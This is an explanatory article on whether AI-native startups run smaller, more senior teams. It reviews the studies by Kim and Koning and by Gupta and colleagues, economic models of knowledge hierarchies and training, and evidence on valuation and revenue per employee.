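The kinds of jobs missing from AI-native startups support Kim and Koning's interpretation. Cursor and GitHub Copilot help people write code, so if they were the main cause of the smaller teams, engineering jobs should have fallen the most. But engineers' share of staff is five percentage points (13%) higher at AI-native startups, which implies about 43%, compared with 38% at conventional startups. A conventional startup with 20 employees would then have about 7.7 engineers and 12.3 other staff, while an AI-native startup with 15 employees would have about 6.5 engineers and 8.5 other staff. Roughly three quarters of the missing jobs are therefore outside engineering, in functions such as operations, sales and administration. These functions include much of the work that an AI product could do for customers.

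The services result is also evidence for the product channel. If AI-native startups were smaller only because they had more frugal founders or more cautious investors, there would be little reason for the gap to be so much wider in industries where staff deliver the service. The product channel would produce this pattern because companies in those industries have the most work to move into software. The process channel could produce a similar one if service staff gained the most from AI tools, but to reduce a team by 70%, each remaining person would have to do the work of more than three people.

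How the gap changes as companies grow could help separate the two channels. In the invented example at the start of this section, the startup with AI in its product is 60% smaller than the conventional one at 400 customers and 86% smaller at 4,000. For the startup whose staff use AI tools, the gap grows only from 15% to 22%. Buteau reports that the real gap lasts for at least three years after startups leave Y Combinator. Either channel could produce a lasting gap, but a gap that widened sharply as companies gained customers would be evidence for the product channel.

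The higher share of engineers is less decisive evidence, because better tools can also make engineers more worth hiring. If one engineer with a coding assistant can build what used to take two, a startup may use the savings to build a second product instead of keeping its team small. The process channel could then increase what engineers accomplish without reducing their number, while AI in the product limits the need for other staff.

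## Why would AI reduce junior jobs more than senior ones?

If AI takes over work at these startups, it isn't obvious that juniors would lose out most. Studies of individual workers usually find that AI helps novices more than veterans. The best known, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a large software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. With its help, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

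With the assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant spread the best agents' habits. Some accounts still quote a 34% gain for novices, which comes from the study's 2023 draft.

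Results from other occupations are similar. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) lists studies of programmers, consultants and taxi drivers. In one set of experiments with 4,867 software developers, those using an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained the most. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found signs that an AI tool disrupted the workflows of the best customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba.

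Results like these should make juniors more attractive to employers. If a veteran resolves three issues an hour and a novice who costs 70% as much resolves two, the novice costs 5% more per issue. If AI makes the novice 30% faster and doesn't change the veteran's speed, the novice becomes 19% cheaper per issue than the veteran. Yet AI-native startups have a lower share of entry-level workers and a higher share of senior staff than their peers.

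The call-centre study can't explain this, because it measures how well people work after they are hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, the company's demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. They note that firms could respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by developing AI that replaces them.

### How a knowledge hierarchy divides the work

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a theory in 2000 of why companies have both junior and senior staff. Experts' time is scarce, so companies benefit when less knowledgeable people try every problem first and pass on only those they can't solve. He called this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy.

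In the simplest version, each worker has one unit of time and uses it to attempt one problem. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems and passes on the rest. Each request for help takes h units of an expert's time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer either. The number of workers one expert can support is therefore

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5 and workers can solve 60% of problems, each worker passes on 0.4 problems on average and uses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of the expert's time. One expert can support five of them. If workers can solve 80%, each uses only 0.1 units, and the expert can support ten.

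The arrangement raises output. If the expert can solve 90% of problems and each of five workers can solve 60%, the team solves 4.5 problems on average. The same six people working alone would solve only 3.9 (five times 0.6, plus the expert's 0.9).

Under this formula, AI that only made juniors better at their jobs would increase their share of the staff, which makes a fall in that share harder to explain. For example, if an AI assistant raises workers' knowledge from 0.6 to 0.8, each expert can support ten juniors instead of five, and the junior share of the team rises from 83% to 91%.

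### AI that works alone and AI that advises

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to the knowledge hierarchy. In their model, companies can rent any number of AI agents that all have the same knowledge. The effects depend on what the AI can do and how much it knows:

- **Autonomous AI** can do everything a person with the same knowledge can, including attempting problems without a human. **Non-autonomous AI** can only advise a person who does the work.
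- **Basic AI** knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived. **Advanced AI** knows as much as someone who was an expert.

Basic autonomous AI competes with less knowledgeable people for routine work. The best experts switch from supporting human workers to supervising AI, and the most knowledgeable workers become experts. The remaining workers rely on weaker experts. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to cheap AI labour. The least knowledgeable people lose, unless the AI is near the top of the basic range.

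Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. It takes over some of the experts' advisory work, so the weaker experts go back to routine work. People with middling knowledge lose, while the least knowledgeable gain from better advice and the most knowledgeable gain from being able to supervise very capable AI workers.

AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. But the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI, because some of the available computing power goes unused.

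Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with an economy in which h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Basic AI has a knowledge level of 0.425, and advanced AI has 0.85. The table shows wages at the two extremes, measured in solved problems. The figures for AI that only advises follow from the model's equations.

| Kind of AI | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
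|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic, only advises | 0.43 | at most 2.00 |
| Advanced, only advises | 0.85 | at most 2.00 |

Only basic AI that works alone makes the least knowledgeable person worse off. It also raises the share of people in expert roles from 24% to 47%.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) predict that basic autonomous AI makes firms smaller, measured by output, and less productive, while advanced autonomous AI makes them larger and more productive. In their example, the largest firm solves about 8.5 problems without AI, 3.5 with basic AI and 13 with advanced AI. With either kind of AI, it consists of one human expert and a team of AI agents. If a firm instead uses AI that only advises in place of a human expert, it employs one person fewer but keeps all its juniors.

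Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, argues that novices benefited in the call centre because the company used AI to advise them, while junior jobs disappear where companies use AI to do the work. If he is right, the effect on junior workers depends heavily on how managers choose to use the technology.

### How well the model fits the startups

Of the four cases, basic AI that works alone fits Kim and Koning's findings best. It predicts fewer juniors and a higher share of senior people. It also predicts smaller human teams with fewer levels, because AI agents do the work at the bottom of the hierarchy and aren't counted as staff. The product channel works in much the same way, because an AI tutor or support agent that deals with customers directly does routine work by itself, even though the startup sells it as a product.

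The startups' products offer a possible test of the model. Some aim to automate whole tasks, while others help workers do them. If the model is right, and the startups use AI the same way their customers do, the entry-level share should be lower at startups whose products aim to automate whole tasks.

The model is too extreme, though. In the example, firms that use AI as workers employ no human juniors, but entry-level workers make up roughly 23% of the staff at AI-native startups. Ide and Talamàs expect the real effects to fall between their cases, because most AI systems can do some tasks alone and only assist with others.

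AI-native startups have relatively more senior staff but fewer managers. This is harder to explain with the model because its experts resemble both senior engineers, who solve the hardest problems, and managers, who oversee teams. The difference makes sense if companies still need senior engineers to solve problems that AI agents can't, but don't need managers to handle leave or disputes for agents as they do for employees. The model can't show this because solving hard problems is its experts' only job.

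Ide and Talamàs's prediction that basic AI makes firms less productive doesn't apply to firms that use AI as workers, so it doesn't conflict with the comparable valuations of the smaller AI-native startups. They compare the whole economy before and after AI, and the new, less productive firms are those led by people who used to be workers. In the example, the weakest firm's productivity falls from 0.76 to 0.53, but every firm with AI workers has a productivity of at least 0.70. After AI arrives, the firms with AI workers are more productive than the rest.

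Ide and Talamàs also define productivity as output per unit of human or AI time, not per employee. Without AI, the most productive firm in their example has about 8.5 workers and one expert, and solves 0.9 problems per person. With basic AI, the most productive firm has one person and solves 3.5 problems. Output per employee almost quadruples, but productivity as they define it stays the same. Testing the prediction on real startups would require data on how much work their AI systems do.

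The model is also of little use for studying unemployment, because it assumes there is always more work than people and AI can do. Displaced juniors therefore find work elsewhere, possibly at lower pay. In an extension of the model, Ide and Talamàs instead assume that computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

The higher share of senior staff at AI-native startups suggests that, at least up to January 2025, experience was still valuable for work that AI could not do. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI compresses the career ladder, because recent hires can soon match experienced colleagues. If that were the main effect, AI-native startups would have less reason to pay for experience and would be expected to employ more juniors.

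### How juniors pay for their training

The knowledge hierarchy explains who does the work today, but junior jobs also train people for senior ones. Companies are reluctant to pay for skills that employees can take to a competitor, a problem the economist Gary Becker described. Many professions solve it by having juniors do useful work while they learn. According to Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. The lawyer accepts lower pay in return for training, and the firm makes money before the lawyer leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, juniors have less work to offer in exchange for training.

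In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain mathematically. They assume that juniors can't afford to buy their training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later. In their model, AI has two opposing effects. It raises the level of skill a junior needs to be more useful than AI alone, and it may also raise the amount a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

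The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

R = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who only just outperforms AI

If R is greater than e, Euler's number (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. For example, if a novice has to produce $60,000 of work a year to outperform AI, and an expert with AI produces $200,000, R is 200,000/60,000, or about 3.3, and the guarantee holds. If AI improves until the novice has to produce $100,000, while the expert still produces $200,000, R falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. The expert's output would have to rise to about $272,000 to restore it.

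A simplified version of the theory shows where e comes from. A trainee works unpaid for T years and could leave at any time to earn what their current skills are worth. To make staying worthwhile, the senior has to hold back some knowledge until the end. If a fully trained person produces Y a year and people discount future income at a rate r, the trainee's output t years into the training can be at most

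Y × e^(−r(T − t))

Adding up this output over the whole training period, in today's money, gives the senior's profit:

T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the trainee has to start with less knowledge and produces less each year. The best training length for the senior is T = 1/r, or five years if r is 20%. The trainee then starts out producing Y/e, about 37% of an expert's output. AI that can't match this level doesn't affect the bargain. If AI is better than that, the senior has to teach more at the start, which leaves less knowledge to trade for work.

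Apprenticeships can continue after the ratio falls below e. In the simplified version, if an expert's output stays the same, a ratio of 2 makes training 31% shorter but reduces the senior's profit by only 6%. With a ratio of 1.5, training is 59% shorter and profit is 27% lower. Hiring and onboarding costs can then use up the remaining profit.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article based on an interview with Rayo, applies the theory to law firms. Junior lawyers who skip the menial work can bill more from the start, but they finish their training sooner, so the partners have less time to profit from them. The firm still gains if AI raises the value of its most advanced juniors enough.

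This theory fits startups only loosely. A young company that may run out of money in two years has little reason to train someone who will become profitable in the third, and it can hire people whom larger companies have already trained. This is also true of conventional startups, so it doesn't explain why AI-native ones have fewer juniors. AI widens that gap only if it takes over more of the work that would have let juniors at AI-native startups pay for themselves immediately.

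### Where future experts would come from

If enough employers stop training juniors, they could eventually run short of seniors. Each company saves money by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this doesn't work if every company does it. Rayo warns in the Kellogg Insight interview that society could start losing knowledge instead of accumulating it.

AI-native startups are too small to cause such a shortage on their own. The 990 in the Y Combinator sample average 13 employees each, or about 13,000 in total. An entry-level share four percentage points lower means about 500 fewer junior jobs. The worry is that much larger employers will adopt the same staffing pattern.

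AI can also change whom junior workers learn from. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy where novices learn by working beside experts and eventually become as good as their mentors. In the model, when AI takes over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices work for weaker experts instead. Output rises at first because more teams can operate. But fewer people learn from the best experts, so growth can slow even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

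Novices would like to pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. AI may also have an offsetting effect, by saving experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points more towards the harmful effect.

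Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) present another model in *Immiserizing Automation*, in which a shortage can develop even when training and credit markets work perfectly. They argue that automating junior tasks lowers pay early in a career and raises it later. People prefer to have money sooner, so fewer choose careers that begin with a long period of low pay.

In their wage formulas, mediocre automation, which is only slightly cheaper than junior labour, discourages people from becoming experts, while much cheaper automation encourages them. If a junior earns 0.40 and a senior 0.60, automation that is 10% cheaper than junior labour lowers junior pay to 0.36 and raises senior pay to about 0.64. Total career pay barely changes, but with 50% interest between the two stages, or about 2% a year for 20 years, its value at the start of the career falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Automation that is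 75% cheaper lowers junior pay to 0.10 but raises senior pay to 1.51, which increases that starting value to 1.11.

Asriyan and colleagues found some support for this in American census data. Employment fell more in industries where automation mainly affected junior tasks. However, the data cover robots and conventional software, and generative AI may affect learning differently.

Several policies could help keep training worthwhile. Silicon Continent points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training. Rayo prefers better university education, so that graduates start out more capable than AI. This would help people get a first job, but practical judgement is hard to teach at university.

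### Could AI make juniors worth hiring?

The call-centre study is also the best evidence against the fear of a shortage. Novices with the assistant reached the six-month standard in two months, and they seem to have kept what they learned. When the AI system failed unexpectedly, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had access to it. The improvement was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Newer workers also became less likely to quit.

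But people can become proficient in this job within months. It's less clear that AI can shorten the path to becoming a good surgeon or software architect, which takes years of seeing the consequences of decisions. Faster learning also doesn't guarantee more hiring. In Garicano and Rayo's theory, employers profit from juniors during training, so a shorter apprenticeship can make juniors less attractive to hire.

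Faster learning might explain some of the lower entry-level share at AI-native startups, because juniors who learn faster can be promoted sooner. Suppose juniors normally spend 24 months at entry level, and AI reduces this to about 20. If companies hire as many juniors as before and keep them after promotion, the number at entry level falls by about 15% while total staff stays the same. Most of the startups are too young for this to explain the whole difference, but data on promotions could show whether it explains part of it.

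Juniors could also become more attractive to employers if AI raised the productivity of fully trained workers faster than it took over entry-level work. In the Kellogg Insight interview, Rayo describes a future in which juniors start with more advanced work and become ever more productive once fully trained. For now, AI's effect on entry-level work is easier to see. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* lists research, documentation, data cleanup, basic coding and preliminary analysis among the entry-level tasks that AI is streamlining or absorbing.

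## Does AI cause the difference?

Kim and Koning call their results correlations because founders choose whether to build on AI. Those who do may differ from other founders in ways that would keep their teams small and senior even if AI saved no work. Gupta and colleagues ran a stronger test by following the same startups before and after generative AI became widely available. They found that employment fell at startups whose work AI could do, but the effect at a typical startup was only about 3% and came mainly from people leaving, not from less hiring.

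### What else could keep the teams small

The industry-cohort comparison deals with some rival explanations better than others.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce smaller or more senior teams | Does the comparison remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Younger firms | New startups have had less time to hire | Mostly for Y Combinator startups, less so in the PitchBook sample |
| Technical founders | Founders who can program need fewer staff and may prefer experienced engineers | No |
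| More engineering work | Difficult products need engineers first, and sales or support staff later | Only differences between industries |
| Location | Silicon Valley has many experienced engineers, but they are expensive | No |
| Investor enthusiasm | Investors may back AI startups earlier, while their teams are still small | Only changes that affect a whole industry and cohort |
| AI tags adopted for marketing | Small, technical startups may be the quickest to add the tag | No |

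Some of these explanations could work together. Burleigh quotes Kim and Koning's finding that AI-native startups are "geographically concentrated in Silicon Valley", and these startups raise about as much money as others. Suppose two startups each have $3 million a year for salaries. One pays $150,000 per person and employs 20 people. The other hires experienced engineers in San Francisco for $200,000 each and employs 15, so its team is 25% smaller even though AI has replaced nobody. A pay difference of a third is large, but a smaller one could still explain part of the gap.

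Investor enthusiasm could also narrow the gap, because a startup that raises money easily can afford to hire more people. Ordinary startups that adopt AI tags for marketing could narrow it too.

How much of the gap a rival explanation could account for depends on two numbers:

false gap = effect of the characteristic on team size × difference in how common it is

Suppose technical founders run 80% of AI-native startups and 50% of the others, and technical founders' teams are 20% smaller for reasons unrelated to AI. That alone would make AI-native startups appear 6% to 7% smaller (on the regression's logarithmic scale, −0.22 × 0.30 is about −0.07). Technical founders' teams would have to be 62% smaller to produce the full 25% gap. No single characteristic is likely to have such a large effect, but the smaller effects of several characteristics could add up.

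### Following the same startups over time

Gupta and colleagues studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, which they found in PitchBook and a similar database, Crunchbase. They used Revelio's data to count each startup's staff every quarter from July 2021 to August 2025. The startups average 11 employees. All of them existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so nobody founded them in response to it.

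The researchers measured each startup's AI exposure just before ChatGPT's release. They started with an existing estimate of the share of each occupation's tasks that generative AI can do, then averaged it over the startup's staff. If half the staff have jobs in which AI can do 50% of the tasks, and the other half have jobs in which it can do 30%, the exposure is 0.40. The measure depends on the jobs people held before the release, not on whether the company later adopted AI.

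The researchers estimated the effect of ChatGPT using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed rather than how much they differ at one moment. The following figures are invented.

| Startups | Average staff before | Average staff after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed | 20 | 24 | 20% |
| More exposed | 10 | 11.1 | 11% |

In this example, the more exposed startups are 54% smaller than the others in the second period, but most of that gap existed before ChatGPT. Difference-in-differences compares growth instead. The more exposed startups grew by 11% and the others by 20%, so the estimated effect is a decline of 7.5% (1.11/1.20 = 0.925), even though the more exposed startups added staff. In the study, too, a "decline" means that headcount was lower than expected from the growth of less exposed startups.

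Exposure is a matter of degree, so the study uses a regression instead of two groups. In simplified form, it is

ln(expected staffᵢₜ) = αᵢ + industryₜ + stateₜ + β × exposureᵢ × afterₜ + controlsₜ

- **αᵢ** is a separate baseline for each startup. It absorbs whatever stays the same over time, such as a founder's training or a lasting preference for small teams.
- **industryₜ** and **stateₜ** absorb whatever happened in a quarter to all startups in the same industry, out of 686, or in the same state.
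- **afterₜ** is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before.
- **β** is the effect of ChatGPT's release on a startup with an exposure of 1, where AI could do every task.
- **controlsₜ** allow startups of different ages, sizes and earlier growth rates to develop differently.

This rules out many more alternative explanations than the industry-cohort comparison does. If having technical founders or being based in Silicon Valley makes some teams permanently smaller, that alone can't explain the result. The remaining possibility is that something else changed in late 2022 and affected exposed startups more.

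The method is valid only if more and less exposed startups would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but Gupta and colleagues compared the startups before ChatGPT's release and found no difference in trend. The gap opened in the first quarter after the release, widened over time and lasted until the data ended.

### A decline of about 3% at the typical startup

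The estimate of β is −0.078, which means employment at a fully exposed startup fell by an estimated 7.5%. Such a startup would be very unusual, since 80% of the sample has an exposure between 0.25 and 0.50. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026), an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the four researchers work, reports a decline of about 8% at the startups "most exposed" to AI. But the top tenth of the sample begins at an exposure of 0.50, where the estimated decline is 3.8%.

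The paper calculates that employment at a typical startup fell by 3.1%, using a median exposure of 0.405. The summary table gives the median as 0.41, but the text gives 0.31, which would make the fall 2.4%. The higher figure is probably right, because it appears in both the table and the calculation. The 0.31 may come from a narrower measure that counts only an occupation's core tasks and has a median of 0.305.

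The table applies the paper's estimates to both cases. Points are percentage points, and the last column assumes a median exposure of 0.405.

| Outcome | Average before ChatGPT | Change at a fully exposed startup | Change at median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 10.1 people | −7.5% | −3.1% |
| New hires per quarter, as a share of staff | 11.2% | +0.4 points (could be zero) | +0.2 points |
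| Departures per quarter, as a share of staff | 5.8% | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Senior share of staff | 58.8% | +1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| Probability of sales in the top fifth | 17.7% | +4.4 points | +1.8 points |
| Probability of a venture capital round | 7.9% | +1.7 points | +0.7 points |

The effect looks even smaller when Gupta and colleagues simply compare startups above and below the median exposure. Employment in the more exposed half fell by only about 0.6% relative to the other half, and the result was only weakly significant. The main estimate implies a difference of about 1.4% if exposure follows a bell curve, so startups with unusually high or low exposure may account for much of the main result. With a different exposure measure, based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot for, the decline at the typical startup is larger, at 5.5%.

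### More departures, but little change in hiring

At a fully exposed startup, separations rose by about 25%, from an average of 5.8% of staff per quarter to 7.2%. Hiring rose by about 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Together, these changes would shrink a team by about 1% each quarter, and by more than a tenth in total by August 2025. The 7.5% decline is an average over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, so the decline by the end was probably larger.

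Separations include people who quit for a better job, but several results suggest that many of the departing workers lost their jobs. A little under half of the extra departures led to at least six months without a new job. Moves to lower-paid jobs rose by an amount equal to 21% of the average separation rate, while moves to better-paid jobs barely changed. Departing workers also moved more often into occupations less exposed to AI, and few founded companies.

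This evidence is indirect. Revelio estimates salaries from job titles, employers and locations. Someone who returns to university, or who doesn't update an online profile after finding work, may look unemployed.

The remaining staff were more senior. At a fully exposed startup, the share of people at manager level or above rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 3% of its average. For every 100 employees expected at such a startup, about three senior people and five others would be missing. AI exposure therefore reduced senior jobs by about 5% and jobs below manager level by 12%.

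Part of that shift may come from founders making up a larger share of a smaller team. In a team of 11 with two founders, cuts that fell evenly on everyone else would raise the senior share by about 0.7 points, two fifths of the measured change. But people had also been in their roles nearly two months longer at the median, and job titles, as rated by a language model, shifted away from hands-on work such as coding, design and analysis. Both changes are consistent with startups mainly losing newer staff who carried out tasks for others.

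### Larger declines under technical founders

Employment fell by about 19% at fully exposed startups whose founders have computer science degrees, compared with 5% at those whose founders don't. It fell by 14% where founders had coding experience and 3% where they didn't. Founders who had started companies before didn't cut more than first-time founders, and startups with venture capital didn't cut more than those without.

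Gupta and colleagues conclude that technical founders adopted AI faster and reorganised work around it. This complicates one rival explanation for Kim and Koning's results, which is that technical founders have smaller teams with or without AI and so create a false link between AI and team size. If these founders are also better at replacing work with AI, part of the difference associated with them is an effect of AI. Controlling for founders' backgrounds would remove the false link, but it could also hide some of the real effect.

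### What else changed in late 2022?

ChatGPT came out when interest rates were rising and many technology companies were laying people off. If those cuts fell mainly on programmers and marketing staff, exposed startups would have shrunk even without AI. The timing makes this more plausible, because the decline began in the first quarter after the release, and few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within three months.

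Several checks make a general technology slump less likely as the full explanation. For fully exposed startups, the decline is still:

- about 8% without technology occupations;
- about 7% without technology industries;
- about 8% without California and New York;
- about 8% without startups that had already raised venture capital, which would suffer most if investors withdrew;
- about 5% after adjusting for how many jobs are technical, suitable for remote work or easy to move abroad.

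The most persuasive check separates exposure by type of task. Employment fell by 14% at startups where AI could do people's core tasks, and rose by 19% where it could do only supplementary ones, such as documentation for someone whose main job is something else. The increase is very uncertain, but the contrast is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a slump, since there is no obvious reason a slump wouldn't also reduce employment in the second group.

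Gupta and colleagues also compared startups with older companies, using data on 464,877 American firms. At full exposure, employment fell by about 12% at firms up to five years old, but hardly changed at firms older than 25. Young firms may adapt to AI faster, but they are also more vulnerable when money is tight, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for the downturn.

### More output and funding, with the same number of jobs overall

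The exposed startups seem to have produced more, whereas a startup in trouble would normally produce less as it lost staff. Contributions to their code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, rose by 64% at full exposure, though this estimate is imprecise and covers only the fifth of startups that the researchers could find there. AI tools also make code easier to write, so more contributions may not mean a better product. Sales are a more direct measure. The probability that a startup was in the top fifth for sales rose by about 25% relative to its average, and the probability that it was in the top fifth for sales per employee rose by about 20%.

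The probability of a venture capital round also rose, by 21% of its average, and total money raised rose by about 50%, although the second estimate is imprecise. Investors may have become keener on industries where AI was useful, but that alone can't easily explain why these startups had fewer staff, because extra money usually pays for more.

Investors also changed how they financed new companies. Venture capital firms that had invested in more exposed markets made about 8% more first investments after ChatGPT's release, but these investments were about 12% smaller on average.

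To study total employment, Gupta and colleagues compared 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. In the more exposed half, the number of new startups rose by about 6%, and the average new startup was about 7% smaller. Jobs at new companies roughly offset the losses at existing ones. Total startup employment was 0.6% lower, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 1% rise. Because the test compares markets with each other, it would miss a change that affected all of them equally.

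### How the two studies fit together

Both studies link AI to smaller teams with a higher share of senior staff, but they measure different effects. Kim and Koning compare companies that build on AI with companies that don't. Gupta and colleagues study what happened to existing startups when AI became able to do some of their staff's work.

The decline in the second study doesn't depend on selling AI. When the researchers kept only startups whose descriptions contain no generative AI terms, employment at full exposure still fell by about 5.7%. This suggests that internal use of AI matters, even though Kim and Koning found no link between the AI tools named in job postings and team size. However, the excluded terms include "chatbot" and "LLM" but not "AI" or "artificial intelligence" alone, so a startup with an "AI-powered" product could remain in the sample.

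The two results are compatible if both kinds of startups use AI at work, because Kim and Koning's comparison can't detect an effect that both groups share.

However, the decline Gupta and colleagues found doesn't explain much of the 25% gap. Even if only AI-native startups used AI internally, a 3.1% reduction would account for about a ninth of the gap on the logarithmic scale, and a 7.5% reduction for about a quarter. The rest would have to come from AI in the product, the rival explanations, or founders reorganising work more thoroughly when they build a company around AI from the start.

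The studies also differ on how the number of juniors falls. The Next Web and other outlets described AI-native startups as hiring fewer juniors. At the startups that existed before ChatGPT, overall hiring held steady while more people left. The headlines could still be right, because the hiring rate covers all levels, and a startup could replace junior hires with senior ones without changing that rate. But at least in this sample, teams were smaller mainly because more people left, so much of the burden fell on people who already had jobs.

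Kim and Koning found a lower share of managers at AI-native startups, while Gupta and colleagues found a higher share of senior staff at exposed ones. These findings could both be true, because Gupta and colleagues group managers with directors and executives, and entry-level workers with everyone else below manager level. The share of managers could fall while the combined senior share rises. A separate score based on job titles suggests that work at exposed startups became slightly more managerial, but founders raise that score too. An existing startup that loses junior staff may also keep the managers it already has, while a new one may never hire any.

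Kim and Koning's design can capture jobs that AI-native startups never created, which is probably where AI in the product matters most. But it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of founder who chooses to build on it. The difference-in-differences study better isolates AI's effect, but only among companies that already had staff in 2022, which are mostly not the companies in the headlines. Both studies rely on Revelio's data, so if online profiles systematically miss some junior workers, comparing the two studies wouldn't reveal the problem.

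### An experiment with 515 startups

Random assignment would remove the rival explanations, because chance spreads technical founders and good locations evenly across both groups. Kim and Koning used it in another study, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), with Dahyeon Kim of INSEAD. All 515 startups in the experiment received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen half also studied how AI-native companies reorganise their work, while the other half attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

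The startups that studied AI-native companies found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, but their demand for labour didn't change, possibly because AI reduced the work per customer while the number of customers grew. The experiment supports the idea that reorganising around AI lets a startup grow without hiring in proportion. It doesn't show that AI makes teams smaller. Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing how to use AI, not of having access to it.

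Buteau adds in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the results cover only ten weeks and that the labour measure is demand for technical staff. That measure would not show whether a startup had stopped needing junior salespeople or support workers.

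## Do these startups produce more per employee?

Investors pay more per employee for AI-native startups than for others, but this doesn't mean each employee produces more. Revenue data are mixed and usually exclude the cost of the computing that does some of the work. The best evidence comes from the experiment with 515 startups, although revenue gains were largest among the top-earning startups.

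### Valuation and capital per employee

AI-native startups raise similar funding to comparable startups but have fewer employees, so they raise roughly 20% more capital per employee, Burleigh reports. In the PitchBook sample, their valuation per employee is 76% higher, according to HCAMag. Kim and Koning write in the abstract that the comparable valuations suggest "higher value created per employee". In the SSRN version, they use the stronger "implying".

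Some of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose investors value two startups at $30 million each. One has 20 employees, or $1.5 million per employee, and the other has 15, or $2 million per employee. The second figure is 33% higher even if both companies have the same sales. If the smaller startup dismissed three people and kept its valuation, its figure would rise to $2.5 million even if its sales didn't increase.

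Smaller teams alone can't explain the 76% gap in valuation per employee, though. AI-native teams in the PitchBook sample are 12% smaller, which would raise valuation per employee by only 14% if total valuations were equal (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). To reach 76%, AI-native startups would also need total valuations about 55% higher (1.76 × 0.88 ≈ 1.55). Higher total valuations therefore probably account for most of the gap, although the two estimates may not cover the same companies, because many startups keep their valuations private.

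Capital per employee is a weaker sign of productivity because it measures how much money a company has raised, not how much it produces. A startup that raises $6 million for a team of 15 has $400,000 of capital per employee before it has sold anything.

### What investors are paying for

A valuation is the price investors pay for part of a company, scaled up to the whole. If they pay $5 million for a fifth of a startup, they value it at $25 million. That price depends mostly on what they expect the company to become. Suppose investors think a startup has a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion one day and will otherwise fail. Ignoring the years they have to wait, they would value it at $50 million. If excitement about AI raises their estimate to 8%, the valuation becomes $80 million. Valuation per employee has risen 60%, but the staff, customers and product are the same.

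AI companies attracted $211 billion of the $425 billion that venture investors put into startups in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures quoted by the blogger seldo in *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* Buteau warns in *The rise of the AI native firm* that the apparent efficiency of AI-native startups may decline if investors become less enthusiastic.

The forecasts still contain some information, since investors lose money when they are wrong. But it will take years to find out whether the forecasts were right, and startups that can't attract investors have no new valuation to include in the comparison.

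### Computing in place of payroll

Headcount also leaves out the tokens that AI-native startups buy in large amounts from AI companies. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, Walker (2026) writes that AI-native startups are spending as much as ever or more, because token costs are replacing payroll. Walker heads the research team at Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups.

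The effect shows up in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing and customer support. For its *2026 State of AI Report*, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies building AI products. The average margin was 45% in 2025, and the companies expect 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. SaaStr's *Have AI gross margins really turned the corner?* says a good margin for conventional software is at least 75%. It also cites data from the venture capital firm Bessemer showing that the fastest-growing AI startups average only about 25%.

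Low margins can reverse a comparison of productivity. In this invented example, both startups have the same revenue.

| | Conventional startup | AI-native startup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 million | $3 million |
| Employees | 20 | 15 |
| Revenue per employee | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 50% |
| Gross profit per employee | $112,500 | $100,000 |

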